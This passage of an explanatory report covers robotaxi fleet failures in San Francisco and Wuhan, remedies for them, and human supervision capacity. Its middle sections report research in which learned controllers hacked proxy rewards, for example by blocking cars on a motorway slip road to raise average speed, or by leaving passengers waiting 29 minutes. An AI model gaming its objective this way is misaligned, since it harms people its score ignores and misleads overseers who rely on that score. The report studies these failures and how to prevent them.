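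| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights went dark, and the cars had no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended the ride service and hurried to park or recall its cars |
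| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

The power cut was the common cause, but it stopped the cars indirectly. It led many of them to send the same query at once, and they all depended on one group of people for the answer. Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, called this an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars.

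In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, which is more cars than Waymo had there. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800, and according to Waymo's filing, 829 vehicles drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm.

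The city's figure almost certainly counts stops. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or about 1.9 for each car in the area. The regulator's definition covers only stops in which a vehicle needs outside help to proceed, although Waymo points out that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. The count includes some stops in ordinary traffic jams. The stops total at least 53 hours. The true total may be much higher, but at the hearing Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

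In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo vehicles held up emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Three cars are less than half a per cent of the 829 in the area, so the share of cars that recovered by themselves is a poor measure of this risk. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

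Two days after the blackout began, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile phone networks. Smith suggested at the time that the cars might have lost contact with their remote assistants or rejected their recommendations, or that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse. Waymo's explanation supports an overloaded queue, because a backlog of requests can form only if the requests arrive. Waymo doesn't mention lost connections in its filing, so whether they contributed to the stoppages remains conjecture.

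### Robotaxis that block one another

Smith also noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. GSMinfo reported that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. Smith argues that someone may have to free particular cars before the others can move, which is hard to arrange if the system handles each car separately.

Suppose cars A, B and C are waiting in line at a dark traffic signal, with A at the front. All three have asked for confirmation, and their requests arrived in the order C, B, A. One remote assistant answers one request a minute, and an answer is valid only if the car can leave at once.

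| Order of answers | A leaves | B leaves | C leaves | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received (C, B, A) | minute 3 | minute 4 | minute 5 | 12 minutes |
| From the front of the line (A, B, C) | minute 1 | minute 2 | minute 3 | 6 minutes |

The first two answers in the upper row are useless because B and C are still stuck behind A and have to request help again. The assistant halves the total wait just by answering in a better order, which also saves time for everyone behind the three cars.

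The orchestrator can use a precedence graph like SCALE's to calculate the right order for answering the cars from their positions, starting with those that no other robotaxi blocks. If the cars block one another in a circle, no order will help and one has to back out. But the cars in a street may be stuck behind a bus or a delivery van, and the orchestrator can't tell those vehicles to move. At the March hearing, Waymo said it was creating a kind of triage system for operational problems. It isn't clear whether that system takes account of which cars block which.

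### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began to receive reports that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the road and couldn't move. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

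One passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) saw a message promising that staff would arrive in about five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. Another passenger, a Mr Lu, recounts in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* that he couldn't reach anyone and sat between passing lorries for nearly two hours before the car drove itself to the shoulder. A stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous even without a traffic jam. TechNode reported several rear-end collisions with the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

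The share of the fleet that stopped is uncertain. Caixin Global (2026) put the number of Apollo Go cars in Wuhan at over 1,000, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) put it at about 400. A hundred stopped cars would be about 10 per cent of the larger figure and 25 per cent of the smaller one. Nobody has published how many cars were in service. If the other cars were driving normally, investigators should look for something that only some of the cars shared, such as a software version or a server. If the others were parked, the fault may have stopped every car on the road.

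The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", which could describe almost any fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers. Customer service blamed the network, while unnamed industry insiders suggested that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published for the hundredth day after the outage, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. Lu's car eventually drove to the shoulder, so its motor, brakes and steering must have been working by then. That would fit either a restored connection or a software restart.

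A Wuhan transport official said on 2 April that the findings would become public. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. On 5 September, when passengers could again order cars in some outlying districts, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't published the cause or the remedies. The lost connection is therefore a plausible hypothesis that no public investigation has confirmed.

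### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Seven months after the blackout, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time without a power outage. The city had staged a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

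Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to state officials that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks began, and that by the end of the show they were standing in travel lanes and blocking key streets. City shuttle buses got caught in the jam. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymos also got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

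At Lake and Arguello streets, one disabled Waymo held up a line of others, which waited behind it rather than going around. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) quotes a resident who saw human drivers behind them slowly realize that the Waymos weren't moving and overtake them one by one. This is the pattern Smith described, and it is the best evidence that robotaxis can stay stuck behind a stopped car even when there is room to pass.

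Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). It said that some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, while others had run out of charge while idling. The congestion is well documented, but "unplanned" is open to dispute because the city had announced many of the closures weeks earlier, as the local outlet Underscore SF pointed out. Police or traffic staff may have closed more streets that night, and Waymo hasn't published a list of the closures that affected its cars.

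The cars that ran flat were probably already low on charge when they got stuck. Suppose a car has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts while it stands still. Three hours of idling would use only a tenth of a full charge. The 3 kilowatts is a guess, but the real figure would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion. If the cars were already low, a rule that sends only well-charged cars to a large event would have kept most of them running.

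Two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that night, and one, which was empty, caught fire. Those incidents concern how the onboard software recognises hazards, so they are separate from the traffic jam.

### The part played by task allocation

No one in these accounts blames a task allocator, learned or otherwise. Waymo traced the December stoppages to confirmation requests and slow answers, so they count as failures of other parts of the fleet system. The cause of the Wuhan outage has not been published.

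The cause of the July jam is harder to identify. Congestion and closures explain why the cars couldn't leave, but not why so many were there. A value-based dispatcher like Lyft's, which scores each car separately, might send dozens to the end of a fireworks show before the first one got stuck. A hand-written rule could do the same, and ordinary bookings to and from the park could also bring that many cars there. The city had also set up official pick-up and drop-off points along the Presidio.

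To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need Waymo's records of how many cars the dispatch software sent towards the Presidio in each ten-minute period that evening, which of them were carrying or collecting passengers, and when staff entered the closures into the system. If empty cars kept arriving long after the streets had jammed, the software would be partly to blame. The same records for 20 December would show whether the software kept sending cars into the blackout area between noon and the suspension.

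### Onboard fallback

One proposed fix, an onboard fallback, addresses lost connections and slow answers. It lets a car reach a safer place using its own sensors and computers, for example by leaving an elevated road and pulling over at the first wide shoulder. China's draft mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, would similarly require a system to choose a reasonable course of action locally when it can't rely on its connection or on remote assistance, according to 凤凰网科技.

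The fallback works only if the shared fault does not affect it too. If the main driving software crashes in every car, the fallback needs separate software, like the backup controller in the Simplex architecture. A large fleet may also run out of places to stop. If each car needs 6 metres, 100 metres of free kerb holds 16 cars, and on a busy evening most of the kerb is already full. The orchestrator could assign each car a different stopping place in advance, so that the cars don't all look for one in the same street after the connection fails.

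### Staggered updates and separate servers

Operators can reduce the number of cars that fail together by introducing changes in stages. An operator with 1,000 cars might install new software on 10, wait a day, then install it on 100 and finally on the rest. If the new version halts every car within a few hours, 10 cars stop instead of 1,000. A fault that appears only under heavy load, or on a certain date, could still go unnoticed in the trial and reach the whole fleet. No published account connects an update with any of the three incidents, so there is no evidence that installing updates in stages would have prevented them.

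Dividing the fleet among several servers has a similar effect, but makes outages more frequent. Suppose ten servers each control 100 cars, and each is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The average number of stopped cars is still 10, and all 1,000 will practically never stop together. But at least one server is now down almost 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and each failure stops 100 cars. Smaller, more frequent outages are probably better for the city, because stopping ten times as many cars blocks far more than ten times as many streets. The benefit disappears if all ten servers use the same power supply or mobile network.

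### Regional context

Waymo's main remedy after December was to give its cars information about the surrounding area. By the end of January, the company could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would need fewer confirmations at dark signals. It had also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about signals that aren't working. These measures address the documented cause and should work better than hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year.

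A regional setting removes some of the confirmation checks meant to catch mistakes, and it does so for many cars at once. A wrong answer from one assistant affects one car at one junction, but if someone draws the blackout region incorrectly, every car inside it works from the same false information. The setting therefore needs safeguards, such as an expiry time and a rule that what a car's cameras see overrides it.

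The fix is also specific to blackouts. It was in place on 4 July, but traffic lights were not the problem that night. After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could combine dark signals, damaged roads, crowds and failed phone networks, so companies would have to test for these together. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency planning that covers such combinations, including overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews.

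### Early suspension

Koopman also said that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having problems. On the company's timeline, the suspension came 55 minutes after the surge in requests and nearly six hours after the first dark signals. Suspending service earlier would have kept new trips out of the area while most cars could still move.

Setting the threshold is the hard part. If the company had stopped at noon, it would have removed hundreds of cars that were still coping well, while the blackout was also disrupting public transport. Stopping only once the backlog had formed was clearly too late. A threshold could combine several early signs, such as how many dark signals the cars detect and how long requests wait for an answer. Each sign could trigger a partial step. The orchestrator could stop accepting trips that end in the area when many signals go dark,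 and stop all new trips there when the typical wait passes one minute.

After a suspension, the cars already on the road still have to finish their trips and then park or drive home. If they all set off for the depot at once, they can cause another jam. Waymo directed its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back in waves. An orchestrator could plan those waves by first sending out the cars nearest the edge of the area, to clear the road for those behind them.

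## Objectives that leave out people affected by the fleet

During the San Francisco blackout, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance crew, who were not Waymo's customers. A dispatcher that scores its decisions by fares and passengers' waiting times wouldn't count such a delay. Waymo hasn't published what its dispatcher optimises, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts them.

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that software optimises in place of what its designers want. For example, tasks per hour can stand in for useful deliveries, and average speed for good traffic. A planner may score poorly on its proxy objective, or it may reach a good score by doing something nobody wanted.

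### An urgent delivery that never leaves

Suppose a hospital has one delivery robot. Linen and meal deliveries are always waiting, and each takes 4 minutes. A distant ward needs blood within 30 minutes, and delivering it takes 20.

| Plan for one hour | Routine deliveries | Blood arrives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine deliveries only | 15 | never | 15 |
| Blood first | 10 | minute 20 | 11 |
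| Routine deliveries only, on poor routes | 9 | never | 9 |

A planner that maximises tasks per hour picks the 15 routine deliveries every time, so the blood is a victim of starvation.

The planner that uses poor routes also fails to deliver blood to the ward, but the remedy is different. It falls short of its own objective, so better routing would raise its score. The planner that completes 15 tasks already does well on its objective, and more training would only make it omit the blood delivery more consistently. To distinguish the two problems, an investigator can score the plan that people would have preferred, which here gets 11. If the software's plan scored higher, the objective is at fault. If it scored lower, the planner is at fault, although the objective may also be wrong.

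If the objective counts the blood delivery as 6 tasks, a plan that includes it scores 16 and beats the routine plan. But that plan would score 16 even if the blood arrived in minute 60, so the objective also needs a deadline.

### Average speed and the blocked slip road

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks to set the acceleration of automated cars in a simulation where cars join a motorway from a slip road. Most of the cars follow a model of human driving. The true objective was short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the researchers trained the networks on a proxy that replaced commute time with average speed.

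In each of the paper's four simulated environments, the largest network trained had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the traffic simulation, the smaller networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. The larger networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road and never let them join.

To see why this raises the average speed, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway, two are on the slip road, and each has a kilometre to go.

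| | The two cars merge | The two cars stay on the slip road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the motorway (metres per second) | 22 | 25 |
| Speed of the two cars | 22 | 0 |
| Average speed | 22 | 22.7 |
| Average journey time in a five-minute run (seconds) | 45 | at least 64 |

Once networks passed a certain size, the proxy reward abruptly rose and the true reward fell, so the drop was hard to predict from tests on smaller networks. The same happened with two other traffic proxies, one that penalised lane changes too little and one that measured speed only near the merge. A fourth, which penalised acceleration too little, did not reduce the true reward. Of the nine proxies in the paper, five reduced the true reward.

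Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad networks by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. On the average-speed task, their three detectors ranked a randomly chosen bad network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Later research has concentrated on prevention. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. When humans drive, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But people hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation provides no information about that case.

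Their remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the controller brings about situations that are rare under the base policy. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Controller | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, modelled on human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

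Training with the penalty achieved 84 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward achieved. For a fleet, the base policy could be the hand-written dispatcher already in service. But if that dispatcher routinely blocks bus stops, the penalty won't discourage the new one from blocking them too.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy reward using judgements about which of two runs is better. On the traffic task, the method only matched the strongest alternative, though in the other three tests it needed fewer judgements than its rivals. The judgements came from a simulated judge that used the true reward, which already counted the drivers on the slip road. A panel of only motorway drivers might have approved of the blockage.

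In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still fits the proxy. This improved worst-case results on the same traffic task, but they warn that too wide a range of possible rewards can make a controller overly cautious. They therefore limit one version to weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and the distance between cars. That version did worse when the true reward included features missing from its list, which is a serious weakness if the list omits bus passengers.

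### Waiting times in a ride-hailing dispatcher

A proxy can also harm the fleet's own customers. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *RAST-MoE-RL*, trained a simulated dispatcher on San Francisco trip records from 2019. In each zone, it either matches waiting passengers with cars immediately or holds the requests because better matches may become available. Passengers wait first for a match and then for the car, and the objective assigns a weight to each wait. The table shows the average results for one network design.

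| Weights (match : pick-up) | Wait for a match (seconds) | Wait for the car (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 283 | 508 |
| 8 : 1 | 0 | 1,746 |
| 1 : 8 | 2,236 | 456 |
| Adaptive | 181 | 524 |

Tang and colleagues describe both extreme results as reward hacking, but the two differ in the hospital test. With weights of 8 to 1, the dispatcher's weighted wait is 1,746, while the policy trained with equal weights would get 8 × 283 + 508 = 2,772. The dispatcher did well by its own objective while passengers waited 29 minutes for a car. With weights of 1 to 8, the dispatcher's weighted wait is 5,884, while the equal-weights policy would get 4,347, so the dispatcher seems to have failed at its own objective too. These comparisons are only an indication, because the averages approximate the reward used in training.

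Some passengers can also fare much worse than others even when a fleet's averages are good. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, simulated fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, using real taxi demand. They divided each trip's duration by the time it would take on empty roads, so a two-minute delay doubles the ratio for a two-minute trip but raises it by only a tenth for a 20-minute one. Whether short or long trips fared worse depended on the city and the planning method. Among trips of similar length, the gap between districts grew with demand and was larger when trips were grouped by starting point than by destination.

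All the trips in that simulation started at once, as a stress test, so the gaps on an ordinary day may be smaller. Every simulated vehicle belonged to the fleet, so the audit could reveal unfairness between passengers but not a delay to a bus or an ambulance.

### Warehouse robots and injuries

A fleet affects warehouse workers, though they are not its customers. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examines injuries at Amazon using annual records from 141 fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, defined as those that cause an employee to miss work, such as broken bones. They were also associated with 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but no missed days.

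Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common each kind was before, so these percentages can't be added together. If 100 workers had 4 severe and 3 non-severe injuries a year, the changes would raise the total from 7 to 7.7. With 5 severe and 2 non-severe, they would reduce it from 7 to 6.5. A company that tracked only lost workdays would record an improvement in both cases.

The 2023 version by Burtch and colleagues lists its design as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". The basic method compares the change at sites that introduce robots with that at other sites over the same period. If non-severe injuries rose by 3 per 100 workers at the robotic sites and by 1 per 100 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be an increase of 2 per 100. The triple form compares that estimate between two groups, which helps remove trends that affect only one kind of site. The result can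 still be misleading if something else changed at the robotic sites at the same time.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the rise was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported picking targets two to three times as high as elsewhere. People who post online may not be typical, but both the posts and the seasonal pattern are consistent with a faster pace contributing to injuries.

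The study is much weaker evidence about allocation software. Installing robots changes the building, the job and the targets at the same time, and an annual injury count can't separate their effects. Managers may have set the pace, with the orchestrator only supplying enough shelves to keep up. The data also end in 2020, five years before Amazon announced DeepFleet. To measure the software's effect, Amazon would have to vary how quickly the software sends shelves to workers at the same sites, keep the targets and equipment unchanged, and record both kinds of injury.

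The software could still contribute to strain on workers. If its objective is items picked per hour, sending a shelf every 8 seconds instead of every 12 raises the score, and the strain doesn't lower it until someone is too injured to work. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, cites MIT professor Thomas Kochan's argument that companies should design technology and work jointly. For an orchestrator, that would mean setting a safe pace before training the planner.

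### False and coordinated demand

Dispatch software with a good objective can still do harm if its information is false. It treats each order as a real request for a ride. If many people place orders they don't intend to use, or an intruder creates fake ones, the software may send dozens of cars to one place while recording excellent service. Real passengers elsewhere wait longer, and people on the crowded street can't get through.

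This happened to Yandex Taxi in Moscow on 1 September 2022. Attackers exploited a weakness in the service to send several dozen drivers to the Fili district, causing a traffic jam. Newsweek reported that the company had fixed the weakness. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* reports that Yandex also said it had reworked its routing algorithm to prevent a repeat. According to Carscoops, a spokesperson said the problem was over in about an hour. Yandex's cars had human drivers, who could see the jam once they reached it. But each driver had only one order, and only the central system had information about all the orders.

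In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz tried something similar with driverless cars. At dusk, 50 people went to what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and all ordered a Waymo at once, but nobody got in. Waymo charged each of them a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025), or about $250 in total. The company disabled rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) until the next morning (Fortune, 2026).

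Better login security might have stopped the attack in Moscow, but not the one in San Francisco, where people ordered cars through the app in the usual way. A dispatcher can't easily tell 50 pranksters from 50 guests leaving a party, and 50 cars in a dead end are a problem in either case.

False orders can also corrupt a learned forecast by deliberately causing distribution shift. A model trained on requests would count the 50 orders as demand, and the fleet might send empty cars to the same street the following week. Values learned only from completed trips, like Lyft's, would be less affected. None of these accounts attributes either incident to a learned planner.

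### Hard constraints

A hard constraint excludes a plan regardless of its score. In the hospital, a rule that blood must arrive within 30 minutes excludes the plan with 15 routine deliveries. The best remaining plan completes 11 tasks in that hour, four fewer than without the rule. In a warehouse, limiting the number of shelves sent to each worker per hour would protect workers from an unsafe pace but slow down orders.

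A constraint can also be impossible to meet. If two wards each need blood within 30 minutes and each delivery takes 20, one robot can't serve both in time. The software then needs a rule for which ward to serve first, or an instruction to call a person.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone still has to choose them. They are right about harms nobody has thought of, since a designer who forgets bus passengers in the objective will probably forget them in the constraints too. For known harms, though, constraints are practical to check, because an inspector can find a late blood delivery in the records without understanding how the software weighed it against the linen.

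### Prices for delaying outsiders

The designer can instead subtract a price for each minute of delay to people outside the fleet:

score = value of the trip − price × minutes lost by others

Suppose the dispatcher's objective includes a cost of 30 cents for each minute that a pick-up delays another person. Holding up a bus with 40 people for one minute then costs $12. If the trip is worth $10 to the operator, the dispatcher searches for another stopping place. The operator loses some profitable trips and has to estimate delays that it may not measure now.

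Putting a price on a harm still permits it if the trip is valuable enough. With a $15 fare, the car stops and the bus has to wait. Delaying a bus may be acceptable, but no fare justifies blocking an ambulance, so emergency access needs a hard constraint.

Choosing the price is also difficult, as the extreme weights in Tang and colleagues' experiment show. Their adaptive version adds a penalty for late service that adjusts itself:

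λ ← max(0, λ + ξ(g − 0.05))

Here λ is the penalty for late requests, g is the share of requests that are late, and ξ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises if 8 per cent of requests are late and falls if 3 per cent are. This version had a combined average wait of 705 seconds, compared with 791 for equal weights. An operator could use the same formula for delays to buses, but someone would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable.

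Penalizing congestion can benefit the fleet as well. Hu and colleagues periodically reroute the most delayed vehicles and add a penalty for places where vehicles have recently had to wait. In their simulations, this made the fleet more efficient and reduced the differences between districts. But the penalty was for the fleet's own delays, so the result doesn't show how penalizing other people's delays would affect the fleet.

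### Limits on vehicles per area

An operator can cap the number of its cars on a street or in a district. A cap would have helped against both the Moscow attack and the San Francisco stunt, because it works whether or not the orders are genuine. If a dispatcher scores each car separately, a cap also stops it from sending too many to one place.

A cap on the number of cars in a street can delay honest passengers. Suppose a dead-end street has a cap of eight cars, and each car needs six minutes to arrive, load and leave. If fifty party guests each want their own car, they will need seven rounds, and the last will leave after 42 minutes. Without the cap they might wait even longer if the cars block one another, but on a wide street the cap would delay them needlessly. The limit therefore has to reflect the width of the street and whether cars can turn round.

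A more serious problem is that the cars may gather just outside the boundary. Pan and colleagues describe the same effect in traffic control, where a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Caps on neighbouring areas reduce this, but each one makes the allocation problem harder. A cap on one company's cars also doesn't limit the total from all companies. If three operators may each send eight cars, the street can still receive 24.

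### Service floors

A service floor sets a minimum standard for every district or group of passengers. Suppose a city has 1,000 requests, 100 of them from outlying districts, and the operator allows 5 per cent of all requests to be served late. All 50 late requests could come from the outlying districts, which would make half of the requests there late. If the same limit applied to each district separately, no more than five of those 100 requests could be late.

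To meet the floor, the operator has to keep cars in quiet districts, where they earn less, and passengers in the centre may wait longer. A softer approach rewards fairness without guaranteeing it. *HCRide* (2025), a design for a ride-hailing dispatcher, includes waiting time and fairness to passengers in its reward.

Operators can evade a minimum service standard. If the standard counts only accepted requests, the dispatcher can meet it by rejecting distant passengers. An operator can also stop serving a district. The standard therefore has to count refused requests and fix the service area in advance.

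Service floors also protect only people who order a ride, and they can conflict with the other remedies. If 50 people on a dead-end street order cars, a floor requires the operator to send all the cars promptly, but a cap of eight cars on the street forbids it. The cap should take precedence, because a passenger can usually walk to the next corner, but an ambulance can't get past a blocked street.

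## How many machines people can supervise

A limit on the number of cars in a street protects people only in situations that someone foresaw. In other situations, operators rely on staff who can step in. How much those staff can do depends on how many machines they supervise and what kind of control they have.

### Four kinds of human control

A person can approve each decision before a machine acts, answer a machine's requests, monitor machines and veto their actions, or change the rules for the whole fleet. Each kind of control works only if the person has enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

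| Kind of control | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Too little in a fleet that replans every few seconds | Good if the plan is short | Full, because nothing moves without approval |
| Answering requests | Enough, unless many arrive together | Whatever the vehicle sends | Partial, because the vehicle can reject the advice |
| Monitoring with a veto | A few seconds to notice and act | Good for a handful of machines | Full, but only if the person notices in time |
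| Changing fleet rules | Minutes or longer | Totals and reports, with little detail about any one street | Broad, but a badly worded rule can miss the danger |

Having a person approve each plan suits slow work with few robots. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a small pilot in which people stated what they wanted, language models turned it into a list of steps, and the robots did nothing until the person had approved the list. Participants approved all 14 plans and reported a low workload. The time from request to first action averaged 198 seconds, compared with about 300 for planning by hand.

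People can't approve every movement in a large fleet. In Cao's warehouse, the software scheduled movements for 100 robots every 10 seconds, which could mean 36,000 approvals an hour. At three seconds each, that would take 30 people working constantly, and three seconds is hardly enough to check one robot's path against those of 99 others.

People who answer requests have more time, but they usually get involved late. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica at up to 17 miles an hour, and a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The assistant had no chance to prevent the collision.

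### Fan-out and waiting time

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without machines waiting for attention. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without help, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to help it. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, uses neglect time as a measure of a machine's autonomy.

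Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes, the person can help nine other robots for a minute each. With the first robot, that makes ten:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Olsen and Wood conclude in *Fan-out* that one person can operate more robots if the robots tolerate more neglect and need shorter interactions.

The formula assumes that each robot asks for help just as the person becomes free and that the person understands the problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, therefore add waiting time. A course presentation on their work by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, lists three kinds: the time a person needs to understand and solve the problem,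 the time a vehicle queues while the person helps others, and the time it takes the person to respond to a new situation. If the vehicle stands still during the interaction, the first of these is the interaction time itself. Adding the other two gives

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from ten to four (9/3 + 1). This estimate is cautious because it counts waiting time as if it took up the person's attention. The person is actually busy with another vehicle while the one in the queue is out of action.

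In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, including the time aircraft spent waiting for an operator reduced the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. They also tested management by exception, in which the aircraft act unless the operator objects. This should almost eliminate queues, but capacity still fell by 36 per cent because operators took time to notice that an aircraft needed them, so a veto takes up attention even when the operator doesn't use it.

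### Twelve assistants and 800 cars

Fan-out is an average, so it doesn't show what happens when many vehicles need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet where 12 assistants serve 800 robotaxis and each request takes 30 seconds, a car stands still while it waits for help.

If each car sends one request an hour, the assistants receive 800 requests an hour. These requests take 400 minutes of work, which keeps about seven assistants busy. The other five can deal with short bursts, so queues are rare.

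Now suppose an unusual event makes each car need help after every five minutes of driving. The 12 assistants can answer 24 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer about every 33 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands for the other 28, so about 85 per cent of the fleet is standing at any moment. The fan-out is now 11 (300/30 + 1), so 800 cars would need about 73 assistants.

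| Driving time between requests | Assistants needed | Share of fleet standing with 12 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 | about 1% |
| 30 minutes | 14 | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 26 | 55% |
| 5 minutes | 73 | 85% |

These staffing figures are minimums, because real requests arrive unevenly. Twelve assistants can handle at most 1.8 requests per car per hour, so a centre that looks comfortably staffed at one per car per hour will have a growing queue before the rate doubles. The San Francisco blackout produced a surge of this kind.

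After the blackout, Missy Cummings, who led the 2008 study, told Cyprus Mail that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In this example, the backup would have to be 61 trained people available within minutes. It is probably more realistic to reduce requests or the number of cars on the road.

### Experiments with several vehicles

Earlier studies estimated that one person can supervise anywhere from two to 12 vehicles. The estimates varied partly because some participants only watched the vehicles, while others also had to solve the vehicles' problems. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University tested only monitoring in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Their 24 participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated cars and decided which cars to hand over to a separate remote operator.

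Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could handle nine temporarily without a significant drop in performance. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage, handing over cars that didn't need help. One of the researchers, quoted in IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, considered five enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

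Each trial lasted 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show how people perform late in a shift. The simulated cars also ran into trouble more often than cars in a commercial fleet normally would. Each car had a doubtful stop about every 10 minutes, so a person watching nine cars faced nearly one a minute.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, examines why people intervened. When a car asked for help, participants provided it 92 per cent of the time. If that rate held in service, about one request in 12 would go unanswered. When a car didn't ask, participants left it alone 94 per cent of the time.

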